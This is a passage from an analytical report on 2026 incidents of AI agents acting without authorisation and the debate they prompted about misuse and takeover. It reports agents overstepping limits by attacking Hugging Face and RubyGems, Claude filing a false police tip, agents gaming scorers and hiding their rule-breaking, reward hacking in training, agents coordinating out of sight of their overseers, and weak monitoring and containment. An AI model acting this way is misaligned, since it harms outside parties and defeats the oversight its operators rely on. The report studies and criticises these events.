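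The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude bypassed a fee to get data or used a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic rates the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

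### How long it took anyone to notice

Controls on AI agents help only if somebody notices when they fail. The delays ranged from days to months.

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on the wiki | 24 May | OpenAI knew some weeks before outside researchers published on 4 September | Less than 15 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents reached the internet | OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | 12 days |
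| AISI's test | 25 July | AISI saw unusual data transfers on 28 July | 3 days |
| Earliest of the four Claude intrusions | January | Anthropic found it in August | About 7 months |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | Less than 12 weeks |

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) criticises OpenAI for staying quiet after learning that its agents had used the wiki. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case unacceptable. Anthropic found the January intrusion only by going back through old records, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

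Earlier events make OpenAI's 12 days look worse. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on the same download service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to agents taking the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI then found that the agents had gained administrator rights, took the service offline, started a clean copy and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

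Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led OpenAI to its own agents. The two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident only when they compared stolen credentials.

### No villain in the story

These incidents test the reasons people give for the premise that AI systems will not pursue a catastrophe, because no human attacker chose the target and the agents' goals came from ordinary tasks. They cannot directly refute the premise, because none of them was a catastrophe.

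These agents may well have had no mind, but they worked for days towards a result and found another route when OpenAI blocked the first. Searle and Andreessen had thought that a machine without a mind could not have goals of its own.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun expected machines to have no drive for power. The agents collected passwords and administrator rights anyway, because these helped with the test, much as disabling the off switch would help Russell's robot fetch the coffee. But they did not behave as if they valued their own survival. METR describes agents that ended their own runs early, or risked failing their tasks, to gather information for the others. Most of these agents had little working time left or had concluded they would fail anyway, but at least one gave up a large remaining budget after other agents pressed it to.

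This last finding makes it less clear that each agent was only trying to pass its own test, since by the end many were working for a group that no person had set up. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to channels it had not approved.

The incidents most seriously challenge the expectation that nobody will give AI dangerous powers. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet altogether, but they obtained access to Hugging Face themselves.

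OpenAI's staff may have been careless, but a policy aimed at malicious users would have done nothing here.

### What kind of failure was it?

METR, Redwood Research and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz all see the attack as a failure of alignment. They base this on what the agents wrote while they worked. The agents had been instructed to use only the specified flaw, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but they joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

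OpenAI partly agrees. It calls the behaviour misaligned but blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. It also found a likely source in its training, where one agent had to recreate software that it could test but not look inside. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full marks, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

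Many security practitioners see a simpler failure. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, wrote *Control. Ownership. Perspective* in August, after the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. He points out that nobody was watching any of these agents in real time, and that it is unclear whether anyone could have stopped them. He says nobody should ever run such a test without live monitoring and a way to switch the agent off, and AISI has adopted this rule.

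He compares the agents to badly behaved small children, whose parents are responsible for setting boundaries. He thinks an agent's owner should answer for what it does, just as Western governments held Russia responsible when its 2017 NotPetya attack spread to companies it probably hadn't meant to hit. He also thinks the incidents received far too much attention. In his view, no one suffered from them, while a suspected Iranian attack on water supplies in Minnesota, which did not involve AI, went almost unnoticed in Britain.

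Martin is right that live monitoring would have shortened every one of these incidents. But OpenAI's staff received an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue, so an off switch is of little use unless people recognise when to press it. Hugging Face might also dispute that nobody suffered, since it had to call in investigators and the police.

In *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex that even flawless management cannot prevent every accident. FAI compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of hand and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first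 national team for computer emergencies, though a working international network took until about 2005. On this view, governments should treat such accidents as lessons that did relatively little harm and build up their ability to respond, instead of banning the experiments.

The download service fits Perrow's theory well, since a harmless convenience connected agents that OpenAI thought it had separated. The warnings in May and June fit it less well, because heeding them could have prevented the attack. The comparison with the worm is also limited, because OpenAI's agents devised a new way to communicate after the company had shut down the old one, while Morris's program kept doing what he had written, including his mistake.

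In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier (2026) compare agents to the genies of folklore, who grant a wish exactly as worded, to the regret of the person who made it. They give the example of an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They argue that no one can list in advance everything a request leaves unsaid, and they propose measuring how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant.

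That describes the false police tip very well, because nothing in Anthropic's instructions forbade it. It also fits AISI's test. It doesn't fit OpenAI's case, because OpenAI, unlike King Midas, did not get exactly what it asked for. Its instructions named the one permitted method, and the agents spent days trying to hide that they had not used it. They were trying to raise the score they expected to receive, not to follow the literal wording of the task.

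The computer scientist Cal Newport and the technology writer Glyn Moody object to describing these systems in human terms at all. Caution is justified because language models learn from human writing, which makes a message about "sacrifice" or an excited remark about finding other agents poor evidence of a feeling. METR worried that the model it used for its analysis took on the point of view of the agents it read about and may have made them look more impressive than they were. Martin finds "rogue" inaccurate for an agent that is trying to complete a task people gave it, and "autonomous" only half right.

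Better vocabulary would help people predict what agents will do next, but it would not change what happened to Hugging Face's servers, just as Häggström's word "z-desire" does not change a chess program's moves.

### Evidence that could settle it

These classifications overlap. The attack on Hugging Face was a case of misalignment, but it also counts as an accident because the deployment was careless. The disagreement matters because each diagnosis implies a different fix, and some lead to predictions that researchers can test.

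Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one such run among the 79 runs of other models, or about 1%. If poor containment were the whole explanation, these rates should be similar, so the model evidently matters as well as the environment. The difference could reflect alignment, but a weaker model might also stay within bounds because it can't find a way out.

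Researchers could separate the two by counting attempts as well as successes in a copy of the test that is sealed off from the outside world. A well-aligned model would stop at the boundary even if it could cross it.

If the genie explanation is right, clearer instructions should solve most of the problem. The evidence for this is mixed. The ExploitGym instructions were clear about the permitted method, and many agents ignored them. But when OpenAI reran the test with the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents use, including instructions to stay within bounds, the tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. That is encouraging, though OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the wording rather than the rest of the setup.

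Tasks that no model had solved made up only 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If agents rarely cheat when given only solvable tasks, developers can remove much of the danger by designing better tests. But in ordinary use, people will often ask for something impossible without knowing it.

If companies that act on every warning still keep having new incidents that happen in ways nobody had thought of, that would suggest the attack was a normal accident. So far no company has acted on every warning for long enough to tell.

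### A score to earn

The incidents refute the claim that only a person can start a serious unauthorised action with AI. People launched the test and set the tasks, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, planned the attack or knew it was happening. A person who did the same would face prosecution. Anyone who still ranks misuse first needs a different reason, such as a belief that malicious people will do more harm with the same abilities. OpenAI expects attackers to copy and improve on what its agents did.

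The incidents do not show that AI systems have a lasting aim to take power. Wherever METR could read the agents' reasoning about tampering with their records, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) briefly summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The worst examples were similar to one in which an agent proposed a malicious change to a company's code under a misleading description. The attack died down when the agents got nothing useful about the scorer from Hugging Face and many of the runs ended.

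This is limited comfort, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Agents can also gain dangerous access without having a lasting aim. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights.

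## September to December 2026: how the doubters answered the incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was awkward for people who had called AI a tool, because no person had used AI to carry it out. That September they also had to respond to a wave of alarm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on companies and governments to cooperate in pacing AI development and, by Franzen's account, warned that AI might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen responded by ranking misuse as the main danger. Several other doubters blamed the companies that had built and tested the agents.

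### Three admissions

On 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan published more than 13,000 words on the incidents. They sought a middle ground between AI safety researchers, who mostly saw an alignment crisis, and security practitioners, who mostly saw negligence. They also admitted three mistakes in "AI as Normal Technology".

The doubters had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is developing and testing a model. Slow adoption, which reassured them in 2025, does not contain a model during a test. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit before release would have come too late.

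They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they had argued that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. But errors don't drive away customers when a company is only running a test, and in this case another company had to clean up the damage. Of the three admissions, this one probably weakens their position the most, because their central claim was that people can keep power away from capable AI, and AI companies are the ones who would have to do it.

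Finally, they had underplayed jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others that look no harder, so they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 20% to 25% on 95 tasks and from 20% to 95% on five others. Its average over the 100 tasks rises by only 8.5 points, which looks like slow progress, but if hacking is one of the five, the world has become much more dangerous.

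### Danger by danger

The admissions did not change how Kapoor and Narayanan think people should approach AI safety. They think the AI safety community treats rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves because it assumes an endless list of harms would follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather name each harm and build defences against it. They now consider hacking an urgent danger because agents can do it on their own from start to finish. An agent can try an attack, see within seconds whether it worked and try another, whereas someone growing a pathogen needs a laboratory and has to wait for results. They want similar investment in defences against biological weapons and the dangers of military AI.

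This approach makes it less important to decide whether misuse outranks misalignment. If Hugging Face fixes a flaw in its systems, the fix keeps out criminals and spies as well as runaway agents.

But defenders can only list dangers they have thought of. OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would organise themselves through a service for downloading software, and Kapoor and Narayanan gave too little attention to dangers during testing in their own 2025 list. Some precautions, such as keeping backups, help against attacks that nobody predicted. Others depend on the list, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a route that isn't on it.

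It is less clear whether they have changed their ranking of the dangers. In 2025 they called systemic risks "far more important" than catastrophic ones, and catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk. Their summary of how their views have changed since then neither repeats this ranking nor withdraws it. Their priorities do seem to have moved. They are asking for money to defend against hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and they had left military AI out of the 2025 essay. But a danger can be urgent without being the most important, so they could have these priorities and still hold to their 2025 ranking.

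They have not begun to rank misuse above misalignment either. Their term for hacking, "cyberoffense", covers both a criminal directing an agent and an agent attacking when nobody directed it to.

### Containment or alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan still think that an extra dollar spent on controlling agents will do more good than one spent on aligning them. Suppose, for illustration, that agents try to break out in 20% of test runs and containment fails in 10% of those attempts, so agents get out in 2% of all runs. Halving the attempts through better alignment would cut this to 1%. Halving the failures through better containment would have the same effect, so the better investment is whichever halving costs less.

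They believe that control is cheaper because companies have neglected existing methods, which they say would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That is a good argument for spending the next dollar on control, but it may not hold for later dollars. If agents become so skilled that containment fails half the time, they get out in 10% of runs, and the company has to make containment fail a fifth as often to return to 2%. By then it may have already made the cheap improvements.

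Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They say the problem of controlling AI agents is unsolved, and that companies cannot just apply security methods from 30 years ago. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest enough in it.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Later that year they added that control didn't seem particularly hard. But by September 2026 they saw an urgent need for both technical and policy measures. They asked for research into better methods of control, tools that put known methods into practice, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use the tools.

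Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, which they see as one of the main ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. This proposal fits the evidence from OpenAI well. Staff there let the test continue after the alarm in June, and a better alarm would not have helped if they had made the same choice.

### Will the next failure be visible?

Kapoor and Narayanan think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up. They expect AI's dangers to grow gradually, so that people see small failures before large ones and have a chance to respond. They point out that the "rogue" agents became widely known while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely even to these relatively small harms, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

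The order of events supports the doubters, since the incidents came before any catastrophe. The agents' clumsiness at hiding their traces is weaker evidence, because people only know about the incidents that somebody detected. If other agents had hidden their traces well, they would be missing from the record, and the known agents would look just as clumsy. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the break-ins it already knew about, which is some reassurance, but the search covered only one company.

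In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation on the same day as Kapoor and Narayanan's piece, David Futrelle (2026) expected more bad news. He compared the incidents to cockroaches, because someone who sees one in an apartment can usually assume there are others. OpenAI made the first disclosure in July, Anthropic and Meta followed with their own, and independent researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had hit more than two dozen other sites. Three days before the article appeared, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a code library that programmers across the software industry rely on. The researchers who discovered the attack said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

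His comparison has held up as a prediction, because Anthropic disclosed further cases in October, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But the prediction concerns the number of incidents, and many minor incidents would not show that a catastrophe is close.

For that, Futrelle relies on people who work in the field. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind METR's report, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far the agents got, not the probability of a takeover. It is also hard to know what the rest of the way would involve. The agents coordinated in large numbers and kept going for days, but they were trying to get a good score on a test, and the attack died down when it no longer helped them do that.

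Futrelle also quotes the warnings Franzen was answering, from Jacob Coxon and his former Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger. Coxon had resigned from the company over his fears, which makes it harder to dismiss such warnings as marketing. But sincere people can be wrong, and Futrelle's case would be stronger with an argument for Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

Cotra's other point challenges the continuity hypothesis more directly. She fears that future swarms of agents could hide their actions better and that companies could conceal the problems without fixing them, so people may not get another warning this clear before it is too late. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that monitoring will improve too. Which side is right depends on whether companies get better at detecting such behaviour faster than agents get better at hiding it, and a few months of incidents can't settle that. The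 record of 2026 is not encouraging, since outside researchers exposed the messages on the German wiki, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had announced it.

Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. He does not discuss whether misuse is a greater danger, but none of the attacks he describes had a malicious user behind it.

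### Blaming the belief in superintelligence

The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the incidents were serious but thinks the fear of extinction is absurd. On 10 September, he responded to the warnings from Anthropic's employees in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks it will require many more key inventions, because larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that AI systems will make those inventions themselves as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

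Newport may be right about larger models, but he doesn't name any of the missing inventions, so it is hard to judge how far away they are. The age of an idea is also poor evidence against it. Neural networks are older than the 1960s and took decades to become useful.

His explanation of what caused the incidents is more original. He writes that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with few problems. In his account, OpenAI took this fairly ordinary technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released large numbers of agents with poor containment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He believes OpenAI did it because many of its people think humanity's fate depends on who wins the race to superintelligence, which makes them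 care less about damage along the way. He allows that the company may also have wanted an impressive result before selling shares to the public.

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes a similar complaint about a different case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. He says the real danger from AI is mundane and that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse.

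Belief in superintelligence may well make some people reckless, but companies cut corners without it, as Uber did with its self-driving car's emergency brake. OpenAI also said it switched off some safeguards for a different reason, to measure the most its models could do. People who fear dangerous AI have good reason to want that measurement, but it doesn't excuse the poor containment.

The comparison with self-driving cars also leaves out that many of OpenAI's agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and attacked it anyway. A car that crashes has failed at what its makers trained it to do. OpenAI was careless, as Newport says, but careful containment would have stopped the agents without making them less willing to break the rules.

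Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are. In this report's terms, he ranks accidents first and blames reckless experimenters. His doubt that any machine will wipe people out is much the same as Franzen's, but he worries about a different group of people.

He is confident that the damage will stay limited because he thinks superintelligence is far off. But the damage from an escaped agent depends heavily on what it reaches. The NotPetya program had no intelligence, yet it spread beyond its likely targets. An agent much less capable than a superintelligence could do serious harm if its search for clues led it into a hospital's network instead of a site that hosts datasets.

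Newport says that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow AI in general, because systems that drive cars or predict the shapes of proteins have little to do with large language models. He thinks the two companies cannot reform themselves because they are committed to superintelligence. The employees' statements finally persuaded him to call for outside intervention.

### A dog that can bite

Jerry Kaplan, the Stanford teacher who called fears of a machine uprising nonsense, tells Lehmann that a chatbot is like a dog that can bark but can't bite, and that agents are different. This is a notable concession from him, since it means AI became more dangerous when companies let it act. His comparison slightly understates the danger of chatbots, because a person who asks one how to make a poison can act on the answer.

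In introducing Kaplan, Lehmann names two near-term worries, cybersecurity and product liability. Neither suggests that Kaplan ranks misuse first. Poor cybersecurity can let in a criminal or a stray AI agent, so that worry covers both misuse and misalignment. Product liability law, which makes companies pay when their products hurt someone, mostly deals with accidents.

Kapoor and Narayanan also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This would address the problem that a company loses little money when its poorly contained tests harm other people. Hugging Face, for example, could charge the company responsible for the cost of its investigators.

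Liability works less well as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs an experiment with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of its worth, or $5 billion. A company that thought only about its own money would treat the danger as one-twentieth of its real size, so liability suits people who expect mayhem better than people who expect catastrophe.

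### Pinker, Alexander and the nature of intelligence

Steven Pinker had argued in his 2018 book that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had co-written "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate after becoming frustrated by his posts on social media. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he stood by his claim that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, giving the paperclip maximiser as his first example.

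He argues that these stories treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and finally to omniscience. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It is also limited by what it knows about the world, and it can learn more only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only a common-sense idea of intelligence, by which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass human beings. The last step does not strictly follow, because a series can keep rising without ever passing a limit. For example, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reaches 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says that nobody has given a good reason to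 expect this at any particular point, such as just below human level.

Alexander supports this with Pinker's own forecasts. In 2022 the two took part in an online discussion of simple problems that the language models of the time got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to the two already there. Alexander said larger models would solve them and Pinker guessed they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids.

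Pinker has a poor record of predicting what AI will be able to do, which is a reason to trust his judgment of its limits less. That record matters less for his view of what AI will want, which was the main subject of his earlier argument.

Alexander also argues that intelligence behaves somewhat like a single quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, or general intelligence. Researchers have found similar patterns among rats and across species of primates and birds. Alexander sees the same thing in AI, where the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

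The evidence from AI is weaker than it looks because Alexander compares models from different generations. Each new generation has had more data and computing power, which could improve many separate skills at once. Similarly, among children aged 3 to 15, those with bigger feet have larger vocabularies because both grow with age, not because a general factor links them. But if the next generation of AI will be better at most things, Alexander's forecast holds whatever the explanation.

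Pinker describes a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan call jaggedness and, in retrospect, found alarming. An AI that was superb at hacking and poor at everyday judgement would not be a superintelligence, but it might be more dangerous than one that was mediocre at everything.

His point about observation and experiment is a better reason for calm in some fields than in others. However intelligent an AI is, it can't be sure that a new drug works until somebody tests it on patients. In hacking, experiments take seconds, and OpenAI's agents kept running them for days. So an AI limited to what it can learn by experiment could still become very good at breaking into computers.

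### Motives, factories and odds

Pinker returned to the subject in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the worse ending of "AI 2027". A superintelligence waits until people believe researchers have solved alignment, gives them cures for most diseases, and ends poverty. It builds factories and solar panels across the prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 it decides the remaining humans are in its way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Pinker points out that the forecast gave 2027 as the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away, though he adds that its authors' median estimates were somewhat later.

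The story does sound far-fetched, but almost any detailed story about the future is unlikely to come true exactly. A critic could reject the date and the factories on the icecaps and still think AI might kill people in some other way.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satire that sums up the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and awards points to each side. It is not an impartial record, but it covers several of their later arguments.

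According to Robbins, Alexander holds that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. In November, Pinker was still disputing the link between intelligence and a desire for power in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a discussion with Shermer (2026). Alexander and Pinker can each cite the incidents, because OpenAI's agents pursued an aim that OpenAI never gave them but gave no sign of wanting power for its own sake.

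Robbins reports that Pinker regards AI's reliance on humans for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. Present systems do rely on humans for both, so an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. But in the ending that Pinker quotes, the AI builds its own factories and solar panels before it attacks anyone. This reliance protects people only as long as they refuse to let AI run the supply of chips and power, and Alexander believes they will hand over that control.

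Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points", a fair complaint that Kapoor and Narayanan made at greater length in 2024. But the complaint also applies to very low estimates, so it isn't a reason to be calm rather than alarmed.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about AI welfare. Robbins reports that Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", while Alexander cites evidence that a model contains something like a representation of pain. This disagreement has little bearing on which danger ranks first, because an agent can break into a company whether or not it can feel anything.

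Despite this, Robbins finds that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Pinker's safeguards include liability and compensation for harm, which suggests that he is thinking at least partly of ordinary failures by companies. He rejects AI takeover, but that does not mean he ranks misuse first. In 2018 he also played down terrorists and hackers, and neither Robbins's account nor Pinker's choice of safeguards suggests that malicious users are his main worry.

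The table compares Franzen with the doubters who gave other answers.

| Author | Ground for doubt | Top-ranked danger | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franzen | A very intelligent AI would value humanity | Misuse | Restated his case in answer to the September alarm |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | People can keep capable AI from gaining power | Systemic risks in 2025; hacking singled out as urgent in 2026 | Admitted three mistakes and called for much more work on control |
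| Newport | Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence | Reckless experiments by AI companies | Called for outside intervention after the warnings from Anthropic's employees |
| Kaplan | Machines will not come alive and turn on people | Near-term risks such as poor cybersecurity and harmful products | Warned that agents, unlike chatbots, can "bite" |
| Pinker | Intelligence has limits and does not bring a wish for power | No clear ranking; favours liability for harm | Stood by his view that most doom stories are preposterous |

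## Whether misuse still ranks first when agents are capable

Franzen, Newport and Pinker all doubt that AI will ever take power from people, but a person can rank misuse first without sharing that doubt. Someone could expect that agents will soon be able to overpower a government, and still fear their owners more than the agents, because such agents would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to do that.

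### The condition

Four quantities decide which danger is likelier over a given period, such as the next 20 years:

- *q* is the chance that agents able to take power arrive.
- *m*₀ is the chance of a catastrophe through misuse if they don't arrive.
- *m*₁ is the chance of a catastrophe through misuse if they do.
- *t* is the chance of an AI takeover if they do.

A takeover requires such agents, so its overall chance is *q* × *t*. Misuse can cause a catastrophe with or without them, so its overall chance is (1 − *q*) × *m*₀ + *q* × *m*₁. Misuse is therefore likelier when

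(1 − *q*)*m*₀ + *q* *m*₁ > *q* *t*,

which rearranges to *m*₀ > *q*(*m*₀ + *t* − *m*₁). If *t* is greater than *m*₁, dividing by the bracket gives

*q* < *m*₀ / (*m*₀ + *t* − *m*₁).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *m*₀ is 1%, *m*₁ is 3% and *t* is 5%. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 5 − 3), or one third. A person who accepts these figures should consider misuse the more likely danger if they think the chance that powerful agents will arrive is below one third. If agents gave malicious people no extra help, *m*₁ would be 1% and the threshold would be one fifth. Agents' help to attackers therefore makes the misuse-first ranking easier to defend, because its defender needs to be only about 67% sure that such agents won't arrive, instead of 80%.

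If *m*₁ is greater than *t*, there is no threshold. The bracket is then smaller than *m*₀, and *q* cannot exceed 1, so misuse ranks first no matter how likely the agents are. The table shows both cases, with 8% as the higher value of *m*₁.

| Chance that powerful agents arrive | AI takeover | Misuse if *m*₁ is 3% | Misuse if *m*₁ is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 33% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
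| 60% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody has a basis for such probabilities. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within 20 years at 20%, but cautioned that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

The objection is right that the calculation doesn't establish which danger is greater, but it does show that there are two ways to defend the misuse-first ranking. One is to argue that powerful agents are unlikely. The other is to argue that people would do more harm with such agents than the agents would do against everyone's wishes. Evidence that AI will remain a tool supports only the first defence, which gets weaker as agents improve. The agents on sale in 2026 are not yet able to take power, so *q* is still open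 to argument. If agents ever become able to, the ranking will depend only on *m*₁ and *t*.

### Replacing the accomplices

Someone who wants to seize a country by force has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could do this work instead, so that a very small group could seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Somebody at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

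This is the best reason to think that *m*₁ could be high. Anthropic's account of the 2025 spying campaign suggests that an agent can do much of the work of a team of hackers. Replacing an army is far harder, but the person in charge would gain the same advantage, since an AI system that obeys him will not desert him.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives misuse great weight even though he expects very capable agents. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away. He means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work on their own for weeks, and run in millions of copies. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027. He lists five dangers: the geniuses' own intentions, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption,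 and indirect effects of rapid change.

Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to cause mass destruction seldom occur together. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill thousands usually lacks the skill and discipline. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995 but failed in its attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the skills of someone with a doctorate. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

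Amodei thinks the best objection, though people rarely raise it, is that malicious people may not use what AI offers them. A biological attack takes months, might infect the attacker, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because it has to fail only once. He is right that it could fail, but this reluctance still makes *m*₁ smaller than a test of the models' abilities would suggest.

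Amodei says people should worry "likely substantially more" about misuse for seizing power than about misuse for destruction. He fears drone armies controlled by a handful of people, surveillance that can read every conversation, personalised propaganda, and AI advice on strategy. Today's dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and he points out that there are limits to how inhumane people will be. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democratic governments, then other undemocratic states with large data centres, and then AI companies, including, he awkwardly admits, companies like his own.

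A sceptic could reply that nuclear weapons would deter anyone from conquering the world. Amodei is not sure they would, since powerful AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. But an AI that could do this for a dictator would have most of the abilities needed to do it for itself. People who think no AI could overpower the world's armies should therefore lower their estimate of *m*₁ as well as *t*, although they can still fear a government that uses AI against its own citizens.

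If both dangers need similar abilities, the difference in motive favours ranking misuse first, because there have always been people who want to rule others and nobody knows whether AI systems will want to. But a would-be dictator has rivals who want different things, while AI systems might all fail in the same way. Amodei notes that companies share training methods and that all powerful systems may derive from a few base models, so other AIs might not keep a misaligned one in check.

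He does not say whether he considers misuse or misalignment the greater danger. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, or even that theory alone makes it probable, but treats it as a real risk. In one experiment he cites, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway and then started to behave destructively in other ways, apparently because the training had taught it to act like a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, so that cheating no longer counted as bad behaviour. Hardly anybody would have guessed this solution in advance, which supports his view that training can go wrong in ways people don't foresee.

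### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. In November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave three public lectures in Toronto. He opened by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence.

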